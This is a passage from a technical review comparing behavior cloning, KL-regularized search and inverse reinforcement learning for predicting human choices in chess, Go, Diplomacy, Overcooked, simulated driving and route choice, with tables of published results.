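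Unlike the noisy planners used for route choice, these engines don't allow for human error. Adding randomness to an engine's final choice wouldn't change its match accuracy, but it could greatly increase the likelihood it assigns to human moves, which the study doesn't report.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also added a small tree search to Maia, which explored ten lines of play before choosing a move. This lowered match accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and exploring more lines made no difference. They concluded that search harms the prediction of human moves, but later work has overturned this.

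### Newer chess models

Later models improved on Maia mostly without search. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced Maia's separate versions with one network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a sequence model that processes a game as a list of moves, much as a language model processes text. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, a transformer that represents each of the 64 squares separately.

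Monroe and colleagues compare these models on the Allie test set, which has 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, where each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. This set also leaves out openings and moves made under time pressure.

| Model | Parameters | Search | Match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, version closest to the player's rating | 92 million in total | no | 51.6% |
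| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | 52.0% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | no | 55.4% |
| Allie | 355 million | no | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | no | 57.1% |

The margins of error are about 0.1 percentage points. Maia-2 is at some disadvantage because it was trained on slower games. Adding search raises Allie's score by 0.2 points, while switching from Allie to the large Maia-3 raises it by 1.4 points without search. GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, scores 53.7%, higher than Maia or Maia-2.

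Some of the improvement comes from including the history of the game. People follow plans from one move to the next, so their earlier moves can help predict later ones. A planner doesn't need earlier moves, because the current position, together with a few facts such as castling rights, contains everything a perfect player needs. Giving Maia the previous 12 half-moves raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues found that including the last seven positions improved prediction substantially, and that including 31 brought no significant further gain. Tang and colleagues left history out of Maia-2 because they expected its effect to be small, but these results contradict that expectation.

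Most of these papers report match accuracy, but Tang and colleagues also report perplexity, which is the exponential of the NLL per move. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely moves. Maia-2 averages 4.07, and the best single version of Maia averages 4.67. The difference in NLL is about 0.14 per move, so over 30 moves Maia-2 assigns the player's sequence of moves roughly 60 times as much probability. On the Maia test set, though, Maia-2's accuracy is less than 2 percentage points higher than that of the best Maia version.

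Match accuracy and perplexity can also rank models differently. For players rated up to 1600, Maia 1100 has a higher match accuracy than Maia 1900 (51.5% against 48.5%) but a worse perplexity (5.05 against 4.44). Tang and colleagues computed the two scores on different positions, which may explain part of the difference in ranking.

Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, hand-code textbook strategies, such as controlling the center and castling early, and train a simple classifier on how far each strategy has progressed. They report better predictions than Maia's, but only for openings, which the other studies discard because players memorize them.

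### Search that stays close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, showed that search can improve the prediction of human moves if a cloned policy restrains it. They used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, with the original Maia networks. The search simulates lines of play one after another. At each position in a line, it tries the move with the highest value of

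Q(s, a) + c · τ(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result the search has found so far for move a in position s, τ is the cloned policy, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried that move, and N(s) is the total number of tries for all moves in s. When a line reaches a new position, a network trained on human games estimates who will win, and the search updates Q for each move in the line. The final probability of each move is its share of the tries at the starting position.

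The constant c controls how closely the search follows human habits. With a very large c, the tries are distributed almost exactly as in the cloned policy. With c near zero, they concentrate on the move with the highest Q. Jacob and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Grill and colleagues that this procedure approximately finds the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(τ ‖ π)

The first term is the expected result. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are equal and grows as they differ more. For a fixed number of simulated lines, a larger c increases λ, which pulls the policy more strongly toward the cloned policy.

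If the penalty is KL(π ‖ τ) instead, the best policy has a simple formula:

π(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the formula for a fine-tuned traffic model, with the value of winning in place of the engineers' reward. If τ gives every move the same probability, it becomes the usual formula for noisily rational choice. Jacob and colleagues found that the direction of the divergence wasn't critical in practice.

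For example, suppose the cloned policy gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their expected scores are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The formula gives:

| λ | First move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (cloned policy) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

With a small λ, a difference of 0.05 in expected score, which a person may not even notice, outweighs everything the model has learned about human habits. With a moderate λ, the search mainly corrects clearly bad moves, which people would also avoid if they thought ahead.

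The experiments in chess and Go follow this pattern. For Go, a board game in which players surround territory, Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. Each search simulated 50 lines of play.

| Model and players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100, players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
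| Maia 1500, players rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900, players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go network, professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

Search improves all four models at the right setting and harms all four at c = 0.5. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop in the original Maia study to its use of a standard engine's settings, which suit an engine that tries to win. The two studies therefore don't conflict. In both, search predicts worse than the cloned policy alone when it gives too little weight to human habits.

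The largest gain is only 1.1 percentage points, but it is clearly real because the standard errors are about 0.1. Likelihood also improves. Visit counts give zero probability to any move the search never tried, so they forecast probabilities poorly. Jacob and colleagues therefore convert the search results into a full distribution, using a method based on Grill and colleagues' result. They report that this distribution has a lower cross-entropy (the average NLL) than the cloned policy in both games.

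In chess, the benefit of search grows with the players' rating, and the best value of c falls. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply and respond to smaller differences in value. That is plausible, but search could also help by compensating for the network's weaknesses. A network may miss a tactic that a strong player sees at a glance, and search would then improve the prediction even if the player did not search. A better network can also predict well without looking ahead, and the large Maia-3 predicts better this way than Allie does with search.

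### Matching cloning in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is harder to plan for. Seven players secretly write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time, so the value of an order depends on what the others do. Jacob and colleagues studied the version without messages between players. Their method samples up to 30 likely actions for each player from a cloned policy and looks one turn ahead, using a value network trained on human games. It then simulates the turn many times. In each round, every player chooses actions with probability close to

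τ(a) · exp(average value of a so far / λ)

up to rescaling. The average is over the other players' choices in earlier rounds, so each player gradually adapts to the others. The prediction is the average policy over all rounds.

On 226 human Diplomacy games held out from training, the method with λ = 0.1 predicted orders about as accurately as the cloned policy and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of that policy. With λ = 0.001, it predicted people about 6% better than search without the penalty. So planning made the model a much stronger player, but unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted better than cloning. Two agents that learned mainly by playing against themselves predicted poorly, with accuracies of 29.1% and 37.8%.

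### Where planning helps most

The results for Allie also suggest that planning matters more for predicting strong players. Allie's search simulates more lines of play when a person would probably spend longer on the move. Zhang and colleagues found that Allie predicted human moves more accurately with this search only for players rated about 2300 or higher.

Search affects how well Allie plays much more than how often it matches human moves. A few blunders can lose a game but hardly change average accuracy. In online games, Zhang and colleagues set Allie to match its opponent's rating. Against players rated 2500, it performed like a 2136-rated player without search and a 2528-rated player with it. Adding search raised match accuracy across the whole test set by only 0.2 points.

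The best likelihood evidence comes from *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026). Matilda takes the 16 most probable moves from the 23-million-parameter Maia-3. Stockfish evaluates each move, and a small network trained on human games adjusts the moves' probabilities. The network doesn't assume that people choose high-value moves, but it can learn that they do. Matilda is therefore a direct behavior model with the results of planning among its inputs, like the Shanghai route network that received shortest-path distances.

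To isolate the effect of search, Carlson trained Matilda with and without engine evaluations, using the same data and random seeds. The table shows how much the evaluations reduced NLL on held-out decisions.

| Player's rating | With Stockfish | With Leela | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 35,528 |
| 2900–3000 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 10,018 |
| 3000 and above | 9.6% | 6.6% | 3,881 |

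Without engine evaluations, the extra training and the new network improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, so most of the benefit comes from search. The fully trained Matilda's NLL is 21.9% lower than Maia-3's for players rated 3000 or higher, or 18.5% lower in blitz games alone. That group has only 105 players, but predictions improved for 91% of them.

Carlson also reports gains of less than 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800. This is weak evidence that planning doesn't help at those ratings, because Matilda had no engine evaluations for most of these players' decisions. Carlson evaluated all positions for players above 2800, but below that only positions from slower games, which are a small share of the data.

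Another concern is cheating, since a player who secretly consults Stockfish would be easy to predict with Stockfish. In the unfiltered data for ratings above 3000, between 76% and 98% of decisions came from accounts openly run by computers or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed these accounts, but some cheating may have escaped detection.

The results for Go make it less likely that professionals' study with superhuman engines explains the whole effect. Search reduced NLL by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before such engines were available, and by 2.2% for games from 2025. The difference between these reductions is within the margin of error. For strong amateurs, search made almost no difference. So planning seems to improve predictions of expert moves beyond what a network learns by copying experts.

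### Learning a player's habits in Overcooked

In the cooperative video game Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, used roughly three-minute recordings of pairs of people playing in three kitchen layouts. They gave their reward models the game's objective instead of inferring a reward from the recordings.

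The first model tested was the standard noisily rational model, which is the maximum-entropy model from route choice with the total reward multiplied by a factor β. A larger β means that people follow the reward more closely. On human play, neither this model nor a policy trained to score as highly as possible when playing with a copy of itself had a better cross-entropy than random guessing in any of the three layouts.

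One reason is that the model treats every deviation from the best action as a fresh accident. If a cook walks the long way around a counter five times, the model still expects the short way on the sixth. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that a person chooses a whole policy and sticks with it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. The Boltzmann policy distribution makes better policies more probable, but many slightly worse ones remain possible. This distribution is the model's prior, before it has any data on a player's actions. After each action, the model uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the policies that would produce it, then predicts the next action by averaging over the policies with their updated probabilities.

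Suppose there are only two policies, one that goes left around a counter 90% of the time and one that goes right 90% of the time. The left-hand policy earns 1 point more, and β = 1, so its initial probability is 73%. The model gives a 32% probability to the cook going right. This rises to 71% after the cook goes right once, and to 87% after the second time. The noisily rational model's prediction would stay the same.

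A real kitchen has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that receives the situation and a string of 1,000 random numbers. Each string produces a different policy. Reinforcement learning pushes these policies toward high rewards, while a second network keeps them varied. The researchers then sample 50,000 policies and simulate a game with each one. The final predictor is a transformer trained on these simulated games to predict the next action from everything that has happened so far.

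This predictor was trained without any human games, yet its cross-entropy on human play came close to that of a behavior cloning model trained on other people's games in the same layouts. This is good evidence that a reward can replace a lot of data when the model of human error is better.

However, the comparison doesn't show that reward models generally match direct ones. The transformer uses the player's earlier actions, but the cloned network receives only the current situation. A sequence model trained on human games would be a fairer comparison. Laidlaw and Dragan also stopped training the cloned model when it played the game best, which may not be when it predicted people best.

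More than half of the recorded actions are "stay", where the player does nothing, so a model can score well just by predicting "stay" often. When Laidlaw and Dragan replaced the reward-based distribution with random policies but kept the learning from earlier actions, cross-entropy still rivaled that of cloning. After they removed the "stay" actions, the random policies predicted poorly, so the reward does help predict what people do when they act. The noisily rational model looked better on this test than before, but it still did worse than cloning and the Boltzmann policy distribution. The Boltzmann policy distribution was slightly less accurate than cloning.

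### Games with an inferred reward

None of the chess, Go and Diplomacy models above infers a reward from human play. The closest case in Overcooked is GAIL, the adversarial training method from the taxi studies. Laidlaw and Dragan tested it as an alternative to cloning, and it predicted people about as well or slightly worse. As in the Shanghai taxi study, the predictions came from the trained policy network, so the result doesn't test planning with an inferred reward. Laboratory studies of simpler games such as four-in-a-row come closer to such a test, because researchers use people's moves to fit the values that guide a planning model.

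Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the noisily rational model can't explain behavior when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behavior either. In Overcooked, for example, players stand still for more than half of the recorded steps, perhaps because they are thinking or waiting for their partner. Under a model that allows only for independent random errors, the reward would have to explain these pauses, so the inferred reward might favor standing still.

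## Simulated drivers whose reward is known

Researchers write a simulated driver's reward themselves, so they know everything it includes. In Overcooked, by contrast, they know the game's objective but can't be sure that players care about nothing else. Simulation lets researchers check whether IRL recovers the right reward, violate one modeling assumption at a time, and vary how much data each model gets and where it comes from.

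Simulations can't show how people behave. A simulated driver who plans exactly as the reward model assumes gives that model a large advantage, and researchers can only test the deviations from that planning that they think of. The results show how much accuracy a model would lose if real drivers violated a particular assumption.

### A robot merging in front of a driver

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) simulated a self-driving car (the robot) on a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the center and right lanes. The robot starts in the center lane, with a human driver behind it in the center or left lane. The robot does best by moving into the left lane in front of the human, who then slows down to make room. Waiting for the human to pass takes longer.

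The simulated human looks five steps ahead, chooses the plan with the highest total reward, and plans again after each step. The reward favors moving forward and penalizes coming close to the robot, drifting toward the lane edges, leaving the road, and accelerating or turning too hard. The human also knows the robot's plan, which Swamy and colleagues call a very strong assumption.

To choose its own plan, the robot needs to predict how the human will respond. The study compares five ways for the robot to learn:

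- A reward model knows the features and the planning method, and IRL estimates the weights from recorded responses to another car.
- An off-policy neural predictor learns the human's response directly, from recordings in which the robot drives at constant speed.
- An on-policy predictor uses the same network, but the robot repeatedly drives with it, records what happens and retrains it.
- A predictor with idealized exploration also trains on drives by a robot that already knows the true human model.
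- A model-free learner finds out by trial and error what the robot should do, without predicting the human at all.

Swamy and colleagues first trained the reward model and the neural predictors on recordings of the human driving alone. They then scored every method by the reward the robot earned from difficult starting positions, so the results don't measure likelihood.

The reward model did well before it had any data on how the human responds to the robot. Its weight on avoiding other cars started above zero, so it predicted that the human would make room. This was partly luck, since that weight can't be learned from data of the human driving alone. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that with a different starting weight, and no interaction in the later data, the reward model could have done as badly as the networks.

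With the off-policy predictor, the robot never learned to merge in front of the human, because the training data came from a robot driving at constant speed, which affects the human only mildly. The on-policy predictor got stuck too. At first it predicted that the human wouldn't yield, so the robot waited and never collected the data that would have corrected the prediction. Swamy and colleagues report that, with idealized exploration, the network caught up with the reward model after about ten times as much data, although they also describe it as still waiting for the human to pass on average. The model-free learner used several orders of magnitude more data and did worse, but it had the further handicap of lacking a model of how the cars move.

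### Accurate predictions and useful predictions

Swamy and colleagues then changed the human in eight ways without telling the reward model.

| What the reward model gets wrong | Modified drivers |
|---|---|
| How the driver plans | overlooks cars in blind spots; swerves away as soon as the robot angles toward the lane; looks only one step ahead |
| What the driver wants or can do | minds cars ahead or behind more than cars alongside; accelerates and turns half as hard; avoids having cars in the blind spot; drives slowly and stops in panic when a car is close behind |
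| Whether the driver cooperates | tries to stay in front of the robot |

The robot with the reward model earned more reward at first with every driver. Robots using the neural predictors caught up in most cases but never overtook it, even though the predictors had data from a robot that knew the modified driver.

Swamy and colleagues found that with the aggressive driver, the one who tries to stay in front, the wrong reward model helped the robot through a prediction error rather than better prediction. The model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down a lot, so the robot merged. Merging turned out to be the best choice over the whole drive, but the robot's planner looked only a few steps ahead and would have rejected merging if the prediction had been right.

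Suppose merging earns the robot 1 point within its planning horizon and 10 over the whole drive, while waiting earns 2 within the horizon and 6 over the whole drive. With an accurate prediction of the driver, the robot waits because 2 is more than 1, and it ends up with 6. If it wrongly predicts that the driver will brake, it might estimate that merging earns 4 points within the horizon, so it merges and ends up with 10. A robot that planned further ahead would also get 10 with the accurate prediction.

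Errors could just as easily make a planner's decisions worse, or they may make no difference. In an earlier version of the task, the robot came up from behind to make the human move out of its lane, and almost any prediction led to the right plan. It is therefore hard to judge how well a model predicts people by the robot's reward, or to estimate from a likelihood gap how much a robot would gain by switching models. Swamy and colleagues expect that neural predictors would usually perform better, given enough data of the right kind.

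They also took the models trained on the original driver and tested them on the eight modified drivers without retraining. The reward model did better than the networks with five of the eight, including the three slower drivers and the aggressive one. Slower drivers made merging easier, and the reward model kept predicting that merging would work, while the networks received inputs unlike their training data. Transferring a reward usually means that the person's reward stays the same and the environment changes. In this test the person changed, but the reward model's old predictions still led to good decisions.

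### Rewards in a changed environment

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) contains the best-known early tests of the usual case. It introduced the method that Zhao and Liang later adapted to Shanghai taxis. The demonstrators were computer policies trained on known rewards. Fu and colleagues learned one reward that depended only on the state and another that also depended on the action, then changed the environment and trained new policies on each reward.

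In random environments with 16 states, the state-only reward matched the true one and led to optimal behavior under new transition probabilities. The action-dependent reward was a shaped version of the true reward, and the policy trained on it did only slightly better than acting at random. In a maze, Fu and colleagues moved the opening in a wall from one side to the other. Only the state-only version of their method consistently reached the goal, while the action-dependent rewards encouraged the old, blocked path.

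The last test disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy that GAIL copied from the original robot. However, the reward-based policy was trained with the disabled legs, while the copied policy got no further training.

Restricting the reward to states helps because it rules out most shaping. In a state-only reward, the shaping term must be the same for every action, so when outcomes are certain, all the states reachable in one step from a given state must have the same potential. If these equalities link all the states, the potential is the same everywhere and shaping can only add a constant. Cao and colleagues later worked out more general conditions.

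Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can hurt performance. On a simulated running robot whose environment didn't change, Fu and colleagues' method scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with an action-dependent one. In *Simulation Study*, part of the documentation for the reward-estimation package econirl, a state-only adversarial model failed every check when the true reward depended on actions.

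Cao and colleagues showed that this restriction is unnecessary if people are observed in two environments that are different enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition. In effect, the only shaping that leaves behavior unchanged in both environments must be adding a constant to the reward. But this assumes that researchers know people's choice probabilities exactly.

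*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly this can fail with finite data. In its example, a person wants to be in state 1 and avoid state 0. In one environment, actions have no effect on the next state, so the person's choices reveal nothing about this preference. In another, one action in state 0 slightly raises the chance of staying there. The two environments together satisfy the exact condition, but the opposite reward, which favors state 0, fits the choices almost as well. In a third environment, where actions fully determine the next state, a planner with the opposite reward would go to state 0 whenever it could.

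A nearly perfect fit in two environments therefore doesn't guarantee good forecasts in a third. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle that measures how differently the two environments restrict the reward. For small angles, halving the angle about quadruples their bound on the error in a new environment. With a single environment, they can guarantee only approximate transfer to similar ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the reward may depend on the next state, data from one environment can't guarantee the right optimal behavior under any other transition probabilities.

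Later users of adversarial IRL often found that its rewards transferred poorly. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) attribute this to the reinforcement learning algorithms used in training. They prove that a state-only reward can almost always transfer in large random environments, but road networks are far from random.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct comparison with cloning. Each method received 100 demonstrations from simulated experts in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The table shows the largest loss of reward, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 new environments. In the last column, some training environments are much more unusual than others.

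| Method | Training environments | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, most informative environment next | several | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | several | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| RIME, a single robust policy | several | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Behavior cloning | one | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL | one | 18.2 | 24.4 |

With one training environment, replanning with an inferred reward did worse than leaving a cloned policy unchanged. With several, IRL did much better, but when the environments varied evenly, so did RIME, an imitation method that also keeps its policy unchanged. Much of the improvement in that case seems to come from the variety of the data. When the environments varied unevenly, IRL was clearly better than cloning only if the researchers chose them carefully. The most informative environment can be one where the expert fails. In a separate maze experiment, the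 selection method often chose mazes with unreachable goals, because an expert who wanders evenly through the open cells reveals that they are equally attractive.

### A simulated road network

econirl's *Route choice on a synthetic road network* (2026) tests recovery of the reward itself. In each dataset, 200 travelers make 35 moves each on a network of 25 nodes, with four actions per node. Their reward has weights of 1.0 on the cost of link length, 0.5 on amenities at the next node and 1.0 on closeness to a goal. They follow the soft Bellman equations exactly.

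The study compares maximum-entropy IRL with two estimators from economics. NFXP maximizes the likelihood and solves the planning problem at every step of the search, while CCP starts from observed choice frequencies to save computation. Across 30 datasets, the average recovered weights were 1.024, 0.495 and 0.990 for all three methods. Their choice probabilities differed from the true ones by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The methods agree because they all fit the model that generated the data.

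A version of econirl's *Route choice on a synthetic road network* uses only two datasets and adds GLADIUS, a neural network that learns without using the map. The last four columns show the reward lost by following each model's policy.

| Model | Error in choice probabilities | Original network | Payoff changed | Transitions changed | Action penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFXP and IRL | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
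| GLADIUS | 0.266 | 4.26 | 4.26 | 3.37 | 44.42 |

GLADIUS already loses 4.26 before anything changes, so its losses after the payoff and transition changes aren't evidence that it failed to adapt. Only the last column suggests that it did. Its poor fit is also weak evidence about direct models in general, because a simple table of choice frequencies would have an error of roughly 0.04 if the 7,000 recorded choices were spread evenly, at 280 per node. The developers limited GLADIUS to 200 rounds of training. They left it out of the larger run because, on such a small network, it amounts to behavior cloning and did worse than every other method.

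A good fit doesn't guarantee the right reward either. In econirl's *High-dimensional route choice on a synthetic road network*, which has 150 nodes, IRL and CCP had almost the same error in choice probabilities, 0.036 and 0.037. The true weight on link length was again 1.0. CCP estimated it as 0.80, while IRL estimated −0.06, which would mean travelers slightly preferred longer links. A planner that allowed for randomness over only three steps fit worse, with an error of 0.064, but it estimated the weight as 0.95 and lost less reward than IRL before and after every change. These results also come from only two datasets.

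Reward models can do worse than cloning even when their assumptions are exactly right. In econirl's *Gridworld navigation* (2026), simulated travelers cross a grid of 64 cells. NFXP and maximum-causal-entropy IRL fit the same model, but NFXP had an error of 0.0004 and IRL had an error of 0.363, compared with 0.130 for cloning. In one of three datasets, the IRL search ended in a useless policy. Two of the three reward features had the same value for every action in a cell, so their weights could not be inferred from choices and the search could drift. On real data, a researcher could easily mistake such a failure for evidence that people don't plan.

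A wrong planner can distort the reward in a less obvious way. econirl's *RHIP recovers the demonstrator's planning horizon* simulates travelers who allow for randomness over one, two or three steps, like the planner from the Google Maps study. The best-fitting horizon matched the true one every time. For travelers with a one-step horizon, the full maximum-entropy planner had an error of 0.089 with the true reward but 0.060 with the fitted one, presumably because the fitted weights differed from the true ones in a way that offset the planner's error.

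econirl's *Abstract MDP 4* (2026) is the clearest test of a wrong reward. The true reward includes the product of two features, which a linear reward model can't represent even though it receives both features.

| Model | Error in choice probabilities | Original environment | Payoff changed | Transitions changed | Action penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward (NFXP) | 0.105 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
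| Behavior cloning | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 70.85 |

Cloning fits far better than the reward model and also loses less after the payoff and transition changes, even though the reward model replans and cloning keeps the same policy. These changes were evidently too small for the old behavior to lose much. The penalty on an action was large enough, and there replanning with even a badly wrong reward did much better than not replanning. According to econirl's documentation, the true policy would also lose about 71 if it stayed the same, so cloning's loss doesn't mean that it estimated behavior badly.

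Cloning could avoid most of that loss by using the log-policy reward, as in the road-closure example. The penalty doesn't change the transitions, so an analyst could subtract it from the log-policy reward and replan with the same discount factor.

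## Tests under new destinations, places and conditions

Simulations show how much a reward model improves predictions in a new environment when its assumptions hold. Only data from real people can show whether their rewards stay the same when conditions change, and researchers have mostly tested small changes. Less of the reward model has to stay constant to predict trajectories to a new destination than to predict responses to a new toll or the behavior of different people.

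| Change | What must stay constant for a reward to transfer |
|---|---|
| New destination, same network | The reward of each link and turn, wherever the trip ends |
| New place | The weights on general features, such as travel time and road type |
| Changed network or price | Those weights, the value people put on anything new, and the way they plan |
| New population | The rewards themselves, or the way they depend on traits such as income |

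For a model to work in a new place, its general features have to mean the same thing there as they did where it was trained. A "primary road" may have six lanes in one city and two in another. After a closure or a new toll, the forecast also depends on what people know about the change. A different population may have different preferences.

A direct behavior model works under new conditions only if the relation between its inputs and people's actions stays the same. This condition is harder to meet when the inputs describe the situation poorly. If the inputs include the new travel times, prices and distances, the relation may be as stable as a reward.

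### New destinations in Shanghai

Zhao and Liang tested the smallest of these changes, new destinations, on their Shanghai taxi data. They split the data so that no destination in the test set appeared in the training set, and trained each model on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trips.

When trained on 100 or 1,000 trips, behavior cloning predicted much worse than all the other models. With 10,000 trips, it did about as well as adversarial IRL. Adversarial IRL beat the traditional models with only 100 trips, and its lead grew with 1,000, but increasing the number to 10,000 improved its predictions only slightly. The recursive logit's performance barely changed with more data because the model has few parameters.

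On this evidence, IRL's advantage is data efficiency. Cloning trailed IRL when trained on fewer trips but not when trained on 10,000, which suggests that predicting trips to new destinations doesn't require a reward.

Cloning could make predictions for new destinations because an analyst can compute its shortest-path inputs for any destination. The recurrent networks tested in Porto learned a separate vector for each destination, so they would have no useful vector for a destination without training trips.

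Adversarial IRL's policy network, unlike cloning, also trained on trips it generated between random points. If these included trips to the held-out destinations, the network was trained to reach them, although its data contained no real trips there. Generating trips this way is a legitimate use of the map, and it may explain much of adversarial IRL's advantage when there were few recorded trips.

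As in the main Shanghai comparison, the predictions came from the policy network, not from planning with the inferred reward. Only the recursive logit used the same reward to replan for each new destination. It predicted better than cloning with up to 1,000 trips, and cloning presumably overtook it between 1,000 and 10,000.

Many of the held-out destinations were also probably a block or two from one in the training data, because nearly every link in the network was a destination in the full dataset and the average link is 200 meters long. Tran and colleagues recommend holding out nearby links as well, which would make the test harder.

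### New scenes and regions

In *Activity Forecasting*, Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012) applied a reward inferred in one place to a new place. They used 92 surveillance videos, 56 from one outdoor scene (A) and 36 from another (B), in which people walk to a car, leave a car or walk through the scene. An image classifier labels each part of the scene as sidewalk, grass, car and so on. The reward is a weighted sum of 40 features, most of them based on these labels, and a maximum-entropy planner turns it into a policy.

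The model learned, for example, that people prefer sidewalks to the paved parking area. It therefore predicted that pedestrians would stay on the sidewalk even where cutting across the parking area was shorter.

Before testing transfer, Kitani and colleagues compared their reward-based model with two direct behavior models on held-out paths. One predicts each move from the features of the neighboring cells. The other counts how often people made each move at each location.

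| Model | NLL per step | Typical probability of the recorded move |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1.594 | 0.20 |
| Direct model using scene features | 1.935 | 0.14 |
| Direct model using location counts | 2.152 | 0.12 |
| Random walk | 2.197 | 0.11 |

The reward model had the lowest NLL for all three activities in both scenes. But Kitani and colleagues fixed the start and goal of each path in this test, and neither direct model uses the goal, so some of the reward model's advantage comes from knowing the goal. The direct model based on location counts did little better than chance because there were too few paths to estimate separate probabilities for each location.

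For the transfer test, the weights were learned in one scene and used in the other. The table shows the average distance, in pixels on the ground plane, between the recorded path and paths sampled from the model, allowing for small differences in timing.

| Weights learned in | Error in scene A | Error in scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 9.85 | 7.49 |
| Scene B | 10.44 | 8.98 |

In scene A, weights from scene B raised the error by only 6%. In scene B, weights from scene A did 17% better than scene B's own weights. Kitani and colleagues believe this is because scene A provided more training data.

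This is reasonable evidence that weights on general features can work in a similar scene. It is weak evidence about how much accuracy is lost in transfer, since each test on scene B used only about seven videos. Kitani and colleagues also didn't transfer either direct model. The location counts couldn't have transferred, because they belong to particular spots, but the model based on scene features could have. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the success came from describing places by their features instead of their coordinates, which both kinds of model can do.

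Rewards don't always transfer this well. In the Google Maps study, they lost accuracy when transferred between regions. Two scenes from the same video collection probably differ less than two countries' road systems and driving habits.

Song and colleagues (2024) used cellular signaling data to test transfer for whole days of activities and travel. *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as a version of adversarial IRL that makes simulated people visit each state about as often as real people do.

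According to Tran and colleagues, Song and colleagues evaluated both reward recovery and transfer, but the phone data gave only a coarse picture of what people were doing. This matters for transfer because someone whose phone is in a district with offices and shops all afternoon could be working or shopping. A reward for being in that district would combine the value of both activities, so it might be wrong for a district with only offices.

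### A closed road without real drivers

Zhao and Liang also give an example of a changed road network. They chose an origin and destination with 59 recorded trips between them and removed one link from a route that drivers had used. They then recomputed the models' inputs and generated new routes without retraining the models.

Unlike the unchanged policy in the junction example, a cloned policy can respond to this closure because its shortest-path inputs change when the link is removed. The shortest-path algorithm does part of the replanning, so the network only has to respond to the new distances as it did to the old ones.

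The illustration can't show which model is right. The link never actually closed, so, as Zhao and Liang acknowledge, there is no real behavior to compare with the predicted routes. They judge the routes from adversarial IRL to be as expected, but a wrong model can also produce routes that look sensible.

### Forecasting the effect of a toll

The effect of a new price is harder to predict than the effect of a closure, because the data may contain no information about how people react to prices. Suppose half the drivers take a fast road, half take a slower one, and the fitted reward is −0.2 per minute. The city then introduces a $2 toll on the fast road. No earlier trip involved a toll, so the reward's weight on money has to come from another source.

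| Value of an hour to drivers | $2 is equivalent to | Change in the fast road's reward | Predicted share on the fast road |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 10 minutes | −2.0 | 12% |
| $30 | 4 minutes | −0.8 | 31% |

Both versions of the model fit the earlier trips equally well, so the forecast could fall anywhere between these shares even if the reward for time transfers perfectly.

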